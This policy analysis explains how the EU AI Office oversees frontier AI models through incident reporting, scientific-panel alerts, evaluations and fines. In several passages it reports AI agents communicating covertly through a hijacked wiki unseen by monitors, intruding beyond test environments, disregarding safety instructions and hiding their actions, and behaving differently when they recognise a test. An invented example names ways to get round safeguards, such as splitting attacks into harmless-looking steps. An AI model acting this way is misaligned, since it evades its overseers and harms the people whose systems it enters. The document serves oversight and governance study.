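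The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board raises the same problem. OpenAI filed a report on it, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody stole anything or demonstrated measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied. If the Commission expects reports on all such events and companies follow the text of the law, both will think they are right, and the Commission will keep receiving fewer reports than it wants.

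The evidence for late detection is more direct. OpenAI's monitoring apparently missed the exchanges between copies of its model for about two months, and Anthropic found its models' intrusions in a later review of its tests. A broader definition of a serious incident would not have produced an earlier report in cases like these, because a company cannot report an incident before it knows of it. If new models are harder to monitor, companies will probably miss more incidents, which may be why the Commission added that question to the list.

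The companies may also have reported too little, either by not reporting a known incident that they had to report or by leaving important details out of a report. The November questions overlap with the contents of an incident report, which gives some reason to suspect this. So does Euronews' account that the Office found the companies' first documents insufficient. However, the companies supplied those documents voluntarily, so their inadequacy is not a breach of the duty to report. The lack of a formal report on RubyGems is weak evidence, because the law may not have required one. There is so far no public evidence that either company withheld a report it clearly owed.

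The Commission learned of some cases from the press, which is consistent with all of these explanations. This can happen even when a company does everything correctly, because signatories have several days to report most incidents and a journalist or the victim may publish the story sooner.

The Commission could distinguish between these causes by asking, for each incident, when the event happened, when the company noticed it, when the company first suspected its own model and when it sent a report, if it did. A long gap between the event and the company noticing it would point to weak monitoring, while a long gap between the suspicion and the report would point to late filing. If the company had known of the event and deliberately sent no report, the Commission could ask whether it had relied on the definition, the exemption for testing or some other legal reason.

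No public account of the November questions includes these dates. The dates would be easy to request under Article 91, since they are directly relevant to whether a provider reported "without undue delay", and a standard incident report does not include all of them.

If the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, OpenAI or Anthropic would also have to search old test logs for intrusions that nobody noticed at the time to answer accurately. A careless search could lead to an incomplete answer and a fine. The Commission would still depend on the company's logs and on its judgement of what counts as an incident. If the logs do not show what an agent did outside the test environment, the number could be too low even if the company answered honestly and completely.

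## Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Office gets most of its information about a model from the company that made it. The scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts, can warn the Office without waiting for the company to report anything. The panel's formal warning, called a qualified alert, obliges the Office to decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. As of 4 December 2026, neither the Commission nor the press had reported an alert from the panel.

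### The 60 experts

The Commission took applications for the panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The University of Hamburg (2026) reported that more than 1,000 people applied. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, so the panel did not exist for the first ten months that providers' duties applied.

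The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), below "the panel regulation", caps the panel at 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway should have at least one national on the panel if someone suitable applies, and none may have more than three. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. On the European Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members are from these countries, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include two each from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and one from China.

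The panel's members recommend a chair and vice-chair, whom the Commission appoints. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel also includes two other current members of the centre and two former ones. Panel members Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio helped to draft the Code of Practice, so they know what its signatories have promised but also have a stake in its reputation.

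Panel members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. During their term, they may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes these declarations.

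The ban covers only current ties, so someone who left an AI company the day before joining the panel could serve. It also does not clearly cover an expert whose employer has a contract to test a company's models. The declaration of interests should reveal both situations, but the AI Office would have to decide whether either was serious enough to exclude the expert from a task.

### Grounds for an alert and the vote

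Article 90 of the AI Act allows the scientific panel to issue a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a systemic-risk model.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel does not have to prove that the risk exists, that anyone has suffered harm or that the provider has broken a rule. It could issue an alert about a model even if the provider has kept every commitment in the Code. But the words "concrete" and "identifiable" seem to exclude general worries about the technology. If the panel thought AI agents as a whole were becoming dangerous, it would have to name a model and describe what that model might do to issue an alert.

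The second ground is useful for models below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, whose providers may never have notified the Commission. An alert could lead the Commission to designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and its provider would then have the four duties in Article 55.

Both grounds concern general-purpose models as the Act defines them, so an alert about OpenAI's unreleased research model would face the same legal dispute as an incident report, while an alert about GPT-5.6 Sol would not.

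The alert must identify a point of contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.

Members can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. But under the panel regulation, the Commission pays members only for tasks that the Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert without a request are apparently unpaid. To issue the alert, they need a simple majority of the whole panel, which means 31 of the 60 members. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as having agreed. That would make it much easier to reach a majority quickly.

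### What the AI Office must do with an alert

Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office must evaluate it and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 to request information, evaluate the model or require corrective measures. If the Office asks the panel for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel answers, which lets the Office extend the deadline.

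Under Article 90 of the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to, although Recital 163 describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". If the Office decides against using these powers, it closes the alert. The panel regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, though it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents. The Office must also inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before it acts on an alert but not before it closes one, so a closed alert could remain known only to the Office and the panel.

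If the Office acts, the panel's secretariat appoints three panel members to advise the Commission on the measures. One leads the work as rapporteur, and the other two are contributors. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, jointly provide the secretariat.

The Commission can request information from a provider without an alert, so an alert mainly forces it to make a decision by a deadline. The deadline could matter because the AI Office has many other tasks. The office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, considers this nowhere near enough. An alert would also make it harder for the Commission to claim later that nobody had warned it. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*,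 called the panel one of Europe's most influential digital governance bodies. The panel cannot order a provider to do anything, so its influence depends on persuading the Commission.

### Advice, complaints and whistleblowers

The Office can also learn of a problem through the panel's ordinary advice, a complaint or a whistleblower:

| Channel | Who uses it | Subject | What the sender is likely to know |
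|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | A concrete risk from a model, or a model that belongs in the systemic-risk tier | Published research, and any documents the Commission has obtained for the panel |
| Ordinary advice | Members of the panel, usually at the Office's request | Questions such as how to test or classify models | The state of research in their field |
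| Complaint under Article 89(2) | A company that builds on the model | A suspected breach by the model's provider | How the model behaves in its own product |
| Whistleblower's report | Someone who works with an AI company | A suspected breach of the Act | Internal tests, messages and decisions |

Article 68 covers the panel's ordinary advice and also lets the panel help develop evaluation methods and support national authorities. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests. The Office does not have to respond to them by any deadline.

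Complaints and whistleblowers' reports concern possible violations. A software company whose product has failed may not know whether the model's provider did anything wrong, and an engineer may be alarmed by a test result that their employer handled lawfully. The panel can issue an alert in either case if it learns of the problem. But complaints and whistleblowers' reports go to the Office, and the panel regulation does not require the Office to pass them on to the panel.

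### What the panel can see

The panel has no automatic access to Model Reports, incident reports or providers' replies to the Commission. Its members can use published research and their own experiments. If at least three of them ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with companies, researchers or other interested groups. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a company is unlikely to reveal trade secrets there.

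To obtain confidential documents, the panel has to go through the Commission:

1. A rapporteur prepares a request, and at least one third of the panel (20 of the 60 members) authorises it.
2. The request shows that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the documents and is asking for no more than necessary.
3. The AI Office assesses the request within two weeks of receiving it in full. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the provider under Article 91.
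4. The rapporteur promises to use the documents only for the stated purpose and explains how they will stay confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.
5. The rapporteur and the contributors can read the documents for a limited time.

Panel members can begin an alert by themselves, but only a rapporteur can request documents for it. The Commission, which the AI Office is part of, appoints rapporteurs after consulting the panel's chair. Members who want to question the Office's handling of a model therefore need the Commission to appoint one of them as rapporteur first.

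The procedure also covers only documents that the Commission requests from a provider on the panel's behalf, and the panel regulation has no rule for documents the Office already holds. Read literally, the regulation would require the Commission to ask a company for a Model Report that the company has already sent. The Office could presumably find a simpler way, but it would have to reconcile that with the Act's confidentiality rules.

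### A risk visible in public research

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the Hugging Face intrusion. This panel is a 40-member United Nations body, separate from the EU panel, though Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. The UN panel found that current training can produce agents that pursue their own goals, disregard safety instructions they know about and hide what they are doing.

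The EU panel could have drafted an alert from this brief and OpenAI's public technical report without requesting any documents. The difficulty would have been showing a concrete risk, because the UN panel's gravest concern is about how companies train agents in general. The alert would have had to name a model, most obviously Sol, and explain what it might do to people or companies in Europe. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but the EU panel would not have needed a prediction to have "reason to suspect" a risk.

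The Office would have learned little about the incident from such an alert, since OpenAI had disclosed it in July, but the alert could have sped up the response. If the panel had issued a complete alert on 28 September, a week after the UN announcement, the Office would have had to decide by 12 October whether to act. The Commission sent its more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, more than three weeks after that date.

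Public research would add more if it concerned a model the Office was not watching. Suppose a university team published tests in which a small, freely downloadable model found software flaws as well as the most advanced models did. If the model was below the compute threshold, the Office might have received no notification, Framework or Model Report about it. An alert on the second ground could then be the Office's first formal warning.

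### A risk visible only in a Model Report

If a provider reported to the Office that its new model often behaves differently when it recognises a test, but left this out of its public summary, the panel would have no reason to request the full report. It could not request every Model Report to look for problems, because it has to show that it needs the particular documents. Unless someone leaked the result or another researcher reproduced it, only the Office could recognise the problem. The Office could then ask the panel for advice, but it would already have the information that an alert would provide.

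The panel could use a partial disclosure as the basis for requesting more information. OpenAI's public system card for GPT-6 Astra revealed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A rapporteur could cite this and ask for the evaluations behind it. If the rapporteur applied on 4 January 2027, the Office could take until 18 January to agree. If the provider then had three weeks to answer and the panel needed two more to study the documents and vote, the panel would issue its alert on 22 February. The Office's decision would be due on 8 March, nine weeks after the application. Customers could be using the model throughout. The Office would have had the documents since 8 February and might have reached its own conclusion before the panel voted.

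An alert needs the support of 31 members, but only the rapporteur and two contributors could have read the documents, so at least 28 of the supporters would be voting on evidence they had not seen. The panel regulation does not specify how much the three readers may tell their colleagues. Members might reasonably trust a summary from experts they know, but they might hesitate to accuse a company on the basis of one.

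### The panel's first six months

On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. They discussed models that had escaped human control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen mentioned incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models.

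Punto Informatico also reported that the AI Office had followed the panel's advice in asking companies about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests had covered these subjects more than six weeks before the special meeting. The panel already existed then and may have been involved, but there is no other public evidence of this. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports more precisely that, since 9 October, the panel had contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. This fits the follow-up of 6 November and shows that the panel had some influence on it, but not which questions came from its members or how many of their suggestions the Office rejected.

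The Commission describes these as the AI Office's requests, so the panel was probably giving ordinary advice rather than using its own procedure for obtaining documents. If so, giving that advice would not by itself entitle the panel's members to read the companies' replies.

Uuk reports that later in November, the chair and vice-chair met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, a separate body that includes industry and civil society. On 23 November, the panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person. The Office briefed members on its enforcement, and they discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Almost six months after their appointment, members were still planning much of their work.

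No alert has been announced, but the panel may still have issued one. The panel regulation's list of what the secretariat must publish includes members' names, their declarations and the panel's opinions, but not alerts. An alert is arguably an opinion, since warning the Office is among the panel's tasks under Article 68, but even then the secretariat could withhold confidential parts. Still, the Commission's account of the November meeting describes the panel's contribution to the requests without mentioning an alert, and the panel had little need to issue one on the summer's incidents while the Office was already asking its questions.

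## Evaluations of models by the AI Office

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, so it does not have to rely only on what the provider writes in documents and replies. The Commission had not announced any such evaluation by 4 December 2026.

### The two grounds in Article 92

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

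1. It wants to assess whether the provider is meeting its obligations, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
2. It wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level from a systemic-risk model, "in particular" after a qualified alert about a concrete risk.

The Commission must formally request information from a company before it evaluates a model for compliance. Documents that the company supplied voluntarily or under the Code of Practice do not meet this requirement by themselves. The Office can then evaluate the model if the information is insufficient, even if it is accurate and complete. This arguably includes cases where a company accurately describes a safeguard but the Office cannot tell from the description whether it works. The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance, including one below the systemic-risk tier.

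The AI Office can investigate systemic risk without an earlier request or a suspected breach. Christoph describes a qualified alert as the trigger, but the words "in particular" in Article 92 mean that the Office can also act without one. This ground covers only models with systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate a smaller model as one before the Office could investigate it. The ground could also be useful for older models whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. The Office has little compliance to assess before then, but nothing in Article 92 prevents it from investigating the risk.

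In both cases, the Office must consult the AI Board but does not need its consent. It may open a structured dialogue with the provider about internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The dialogue could help the Office decide what access to request, or convince it that an evaluation is unnecessary.

### The access decision

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 sets out the detailed procedure and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission's powers had begun on 2 August.

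To gain access to a model, the Commission adopts a decision that sets a deadline and states the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons and the fines for failing to provide access. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the decision must also specify the technical means and components that the provider has to make available, and it can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without these requirements, a provider could offer a connection too slow for an evaluation, which may involve many thousands of requests.

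The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface (API), which lets evaluators send requests and read answers as a customer's software would. It can also ask for the source code, the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Evaluators may receive every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the Commission can ask for more.

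The Act itself mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". A provider could argue that the Commission had no right to add weights to this list through an implementing regulation, but the Act's open-ended wording makes that argument fairly weak. A stronger argument would be that the evaluators do not need the weights for the evaluation in question, since access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

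The Commission can require the provider to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity when necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the test requests and adjust its safeguards before the evaluation ended. But some safeguards depend on logs, such as monitoring that suspends an account after several suspicious requests. To test that monitoring, evaluators would have to leave the relevant logs on.

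The regulation sets no standard deadline for providing access. A provider can ask for an extension before its deadline expires, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also choose experts through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, or through public procurement.

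When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as earlier appointments to evaluate models on its behalf. It also considers contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months, though a recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert. The provider can object to an expert, but to have the expert removed, it must prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

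These rules could exclude some of the most experienced people. Christoph writes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and that many of these gained their experience by working with AI companies. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, is one example. If the Commission wanted METR to evaluate an OpenAI model in early 2027, it would have to consider that recent work, at least if METR did it under a contract.

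The AI Office has a network of evaluation experts from research institutions, industry and public bodies. In 2025, the European Commission described the network's focus as improving methods for testing general-purpose models. Membership does not by itself give an expert a contract to test a particular company's model, and members from industry may not be independent enough for that work. It is unclear which outside evaluators, if any, the Office has under contract for evaluations under Article 92.

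### Confidential material and the planned test environments

Experts must protect confidential information throughout their appointment, and the Commission has to assess their security arrangements before appointing them. It can dismiss an expert who fails to maintain adequate protection. Such protection is especially important if the expert handles model weights.

Evaluators can work on the provider's servers, which keeps the weights inside the company but makes it easier for the company to observe the evaluators. If the Office received a copy of the weights instead, its computers would become a target for attackers. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings to find hidden risks, and discuss technical safeguards that could protect both the evaluators and the company's data during remote work.

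In September 2026, the Commission said it was building secure environments where it could test the most advanced models itself. According to the German trade publication etailment, which relayed a report by Heise, the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but gave no details. It is therefore unknown whether the environments will hold copies of weights or connect to the companies' servers, or when they will be ready.

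The environments also need to confine the models being tested. If the Office tested an agent's hacking skills with the safeguards off, it would face the same danger that OpenAI faced before the Hugging Face intrusion.

Access also depends partly on the United States. American export controls delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express. The Commission can now order access, but that would not lift US restrictions. A company subject to both might have to choose between breaking US law and risking a European fine.

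### An invented example: checking a safeguard

Suppose a signatory states in its Model Report that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help breaking into computer networks. In its own test, 10 of 1,000 such requests received a useful answer. The company's Framework allows the model to stay on the market as long as no more than 2% get through.

The safeguards have two layers. The company has trained the model to refuse, and a separate filter program screens requests and answers. The Commission asks about both layers under Article 91 and receives an accurate description, but still cannot tell whether they would stop a determined attacker, so it decides to evaluate the model.

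With interface access, the evaluators can repeat the company's test. They send 500 comparable requests, and 15 of them (3%) receive a useful answer. If the true rate were 1%, as the company reported, 15 or more useful answers would occur in only about one test in 5,000, so the company's figure is almost certainly wrong for these requests. The evidence that the model exceeds the company's own 2% limit is weaker, because a model with a true rate of 2% would produce such a result in about one test in 12. If the evaluators sent 2,000 requests and 3% still received a useful answer, chance would no longer plausibly explain the excess over 2%.

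The evaluators would also try to get around the safeguards, for example by splitting an attack into harmless-looking steps or writing in another language. If these methods succeeded in 30% of attempts, the company's 99% figure could still be accurate for plain requests, but its test would not have been hard enough to satisfy the Code. A single success would prove little, since the company never claimed to block everything.

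Other possible problems would be difficult or impossible to find through an interface alone:

| What the evaluators check | Access they need | What interface access alone would miss | Result that would count against the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether customers get the same safeguards | Hosting infrastructure | A stricter filter on the Commission's account | Some customers' requests bypass the filter |
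| Whether the model refuses without the filter | An internal version with the filter off | Which of the two layers blocked a request | The model answers most requests, although the company credits its training |
| Whether the filter has gaps | Source code | Rules that apply only in rare conditions | Requests pass unscreened when the filter is overloaded |
| Whether a thief could remove the refusals | Weights | The effect of retraining the model | A few hours of retraining remove them, and the Model Report does not mention this |
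| Whether the model refuses because it recognises a test | Ability to inspect and change the system's state | Internal signs that it has recognised the test | It refuses much less often when evaluators suppress those signs |

The evaluators could look for special treatment more easily by opening ordinary customer accounts, which requires no legal power, and comparing the answers with those they receive through the official connection. The company might suspend these accounts for sending dangerous requests, but that would be evidence that its monitoring works.

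The evaluators must also decide how to count refusals. In the capability tests that Martino Lena discusses, OpenAI counted refusals as successes. In a test of safeguards, a refusal is the result the company wants. A useless answer is harder to classify, because the safeguards may have weakened it or the model may not know how to carry out the attack. To find out which, the evaluators need to give the same task to a version of the model without safeguards. If that version also fails, the test shows very little about the safeguards.

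Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the external evaluators companies rely on before releasing a model often have limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. The Commission can order better access than these evaluators usually get, but it needs people who can use that access.

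### Staff and budget

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ. In June 2026, Virkkunen put the total at more than 140, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In October, The New Indian Express gave a total of around 125. That figure may come from the Office's own website, where the European Commission already gave "more than 125" in May. There is no good reason to think the Office shrank over the summer.

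Most of the AI Office's staff do not test models, as the Office also promotes innovation, supports national authorities and works on international policy. Virkkunen said that over 40 people worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of two units at 71, one responsible for regulation and compliance and the other for risk management for the most advanced models. In July, the European Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, would advise the Office on testing and evaluation, among other subjects.

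The Commission probably requested the 38 additional staff announced in July to supervise AI systems rather than models, although McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, presents them as a new team to rein in AI companies. In a presentation from December 2025, published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission said it needed the equivalent of 53 full-time staff to supervise AI systems, a job that the Digital Omnibus was about to give it. It planned to fill 15 of these posts by moving existing staff, which leaves exactly 38. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* also linked the 53 posts to centralised enforcement and to a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out AI systems.

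The numbers match, but these may not be the same posts, and new staff could work on both systems and models. It is also unclear how many had started. Politis reports that the Commission expected about 40 more positions to open in the two units during 2027. If these include the 38, much of the expansion announced in July had not yet happened.

Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter on verifying companies' claims, considers the planned staff and budget inadequate. According to Christoph, it recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That figure should be compared with the number of staff who supervise these models, not with the whole Office. If the two units grew from 71 people to about 111 in 2027, they would still be almost 50 short of the recommendation, and some of their staff would supervise AI systems rather than models.

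The Commission is not known to have replied publicly to this recommendation. The closest it came was the answer in which Virkkunen gave her staff figures. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen added that the cybersecurity agency ENISA was providing support, and that access to models would become mandatory where necessary from August. In Agence Europe's account, she did not say how many people the work required.

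The AI Office's funding is also limited. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts it at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute that year. The institute does not have to enforce a law, so it can spend a larger share of its money on testing. However, these figures do not show how much either body spends on evaluations.

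A few dozen technical staff, with help from outside experts, could probably run an evaluation like the one in the example. Repeating it for every major release would be much harder, because the same people also have to read Model Reports, incident reports and replies to formal requests. The Office will most likely have to choose a few models and test specific claims about them.

### Whether an evaluation has begun

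In October, Mondaq described an evaluation under Article 92 as a possible next step after the first requests for information. No evaluation is known to have started since. One could be under way without the public knowing, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to announce it. The EU negotiated its testing of Mythos with Anthropic, so that testing is not evidence that the Commission has used its power to order access.

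On 4 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may not have decided whether their information was insufficient. It must find the information insufficient before it can evaluate a model for compliance, but it could investigate systemic risk without waiting for the replies. The reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor would be a suitable subject, since evaluators could check whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

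### Models not yet on the market

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate only general-purpose AI models as the Act defines them, as Springlex's annotated copy of the article, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* (2024), shows. The definition excludes research models, which limits evaluations as well as incident reports, so the Commission probably cannot evaluate a model that a company uses only for its own experiments. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) is therefore too broad in stating that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

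The Commission has a better case for evaluating a model that a company is preparing to sell. Providers often have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model before release, so not every unreleased model can be outside the Act's scope. A provider could reply that this notification only prepares for duties that begin at release. That is fairly convincing for an evaluation of compliance, because a signatory's Model Report is not due until release and the Office would have few claims to check before then. It is less convincing for an investigation of systemic risk, because providers must also assess and mitigate risks that stem from development.

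The Commission can evaluate updates to existing products more easily because it treats models from the same pre-training run as one model. It could therefore ask for access to a new version of a released model before customers received it. It could also evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could evaluate OpenAI's internal research model only if that model came from the same pre-training run as a product in the EU.

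The Commission claims less than Stan suggests, since Regnier's statement about the testing phase covers only a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. That might justify an evaluation after an escape but would not allow routine inspections before release. The implementing regulation allows the Commission, in urgent cases, to stop a provider from making a model available on the market, so its drafters did consider keeping models off the market. But an implementing regulation cannot extend the power to evaluate beyond Article 92.

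Companies could agree to earlier access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The AI Office asks whether this should include models that the company uses only internally, how long the evaluators should stay and who should assess their qualifications. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September. Unless lawmakers amend the Act, such access to a model that has never been on the market will depend largely on the company's consent.

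## Corrective measures, formal proceedings and fines

If a provider has broken the rules or its model is too dangerous, the Commission can demand changes under Article 93 of the AI Act, fine the provider under Article 101, or do both. It had done neither by 4 December 2026, when Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The three measures in Article 93

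The Commission may "request" three kinds of measure, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text of the provision. The word sounds mild, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Every measure must be "necessary and appropriate", and one of them has a further condition:

| Measure | Further condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None | Complete the technical documentation, or appoint a representative in the EU |
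| Mitigate a systemic risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level | Repair a filter that evaluators got around |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None | Offer a model only to vetted customers, or stop supplying it |

Article 55 is missing from the first row, so Article 93, read literally, does not let the Commission order a provider to file an overdue incident report. The drafters may not have intended this gap, since a recital reproduced by Springlex describes requests under Article 93 as a way to enforce "the obligations" in general. But a recital cannot add an article to the list, and a provider could challenge an order that relied on the recital. The Commission can still demand the missing facts under Article 91 and fine the provider for breaking Article 55.

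Restriction, withdrawal and recall are the harshest measures, but they do not formally require an evaluation, whereas an order to repair a safeguard does. A court would surely expect strong evidence before it accepted that a recall was necessary. Still, being able to act without an evaluation could help the Commission if a model was causing obvious damage and there was no time to evaluate it.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, not for models. For a model, withdrawal would presumably stop new supply, while a recall would also cover customers who already have it. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can do both by cutting off access. If thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a recall is practically impossible.

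Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. Providers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance.

The Commission's power to request measures took effect after the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. The timing matters less for measures than for fines, because a measure addresses what a provider should do in the future. If a company's test environments were still insecure in 2027, the Commission could evaluate the risk then and order the company to reduce it.

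In urgent cases, the European Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, under its implementing regulation of July 2026. It needs prima facie evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation allows these orders only before formal proceedings open. A provider could question their legal basis, since neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures and the regulation is only supposed to set out procedure.

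### How a provider's promises become binding

The provider of a systemic-risk model can also use the structured dialogue to offer commitments that would mitigate a systemic risk at Union level. The Commission may make these commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a company might promise to test hacking agents only on machines with no internet connection and to let an outside auditor check this every three months.

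Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies offer to change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has a similar procedure, which the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) describes as "in effect, a settlement".

Commitments could be attractive to the Commission because they let it obtain by agreement a safeguard that it could otherwise order only after evaluating the model. But Article 93 doesn't require commitments to include a deadline, a way of measuring success or an independent check. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produced only vague assurances, companies would draw conclusions about how willing the Office is to confront them. The Commission can demand more than the article requires. In a DSA case, it gave TikTok deadlines of up to 12 months and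 said it would monitor compliance, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider simply for breaking a commitment, because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", while the provider offers a commitment itself. The safer route is to reopen the closed proceedings, as the implementing regulation allows, and pursue the original infringement. The Commission can also reopen proceedings if the provider misled it, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly, even if the provider has kept its commitments.

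### The maximum fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine:

1. infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
2. failing to answer a request under Article 91, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
3. failing to comply with a measure under Article 93;
4. failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The ceiling is 3% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For two invented providers, this gives:

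| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is always €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

Article 101 sets the same ceiling for all four grounds. Christoph is wrong to give a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model. He may have been thinking of Article 99, which sets those amounts for misleading national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to cooperate, because the larger provider in the table would risk a fine of €1.2 billion by refusing access, not €400 million.

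Fines under the Act are based on the turnover of the whole group, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. If the smaller provider belonged to a group with a turnover of €40 billion, its maximum fine would rise from €15 million to €1.2 billion. The "preceding" year is presumably the one before the Commission's decision, so if a company's revenue doubled during a long case, its maximum fine would double too.

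The fine can be far below the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and commitments made under Article 93 or the Code of Practice. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies, but only in the sentence on setting the amount. It does not clearly give the Commission the power to impose them, so if a provider kept ignoring an order, the Commission might have to start new proceedings and impose another fine.

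### From opening a case to a decision

The Commission can use all its other powers before it opens proceedings, but it does not have to. In principle, it could fine a provider for breaking Article 55 without having evaluated the model or requested any measure. In ECO's account of her November interview, Virkkunen said that the first actions were always requests for information and that investigations could follow. Her statement describes the Commission's practice more than a legal requirement.

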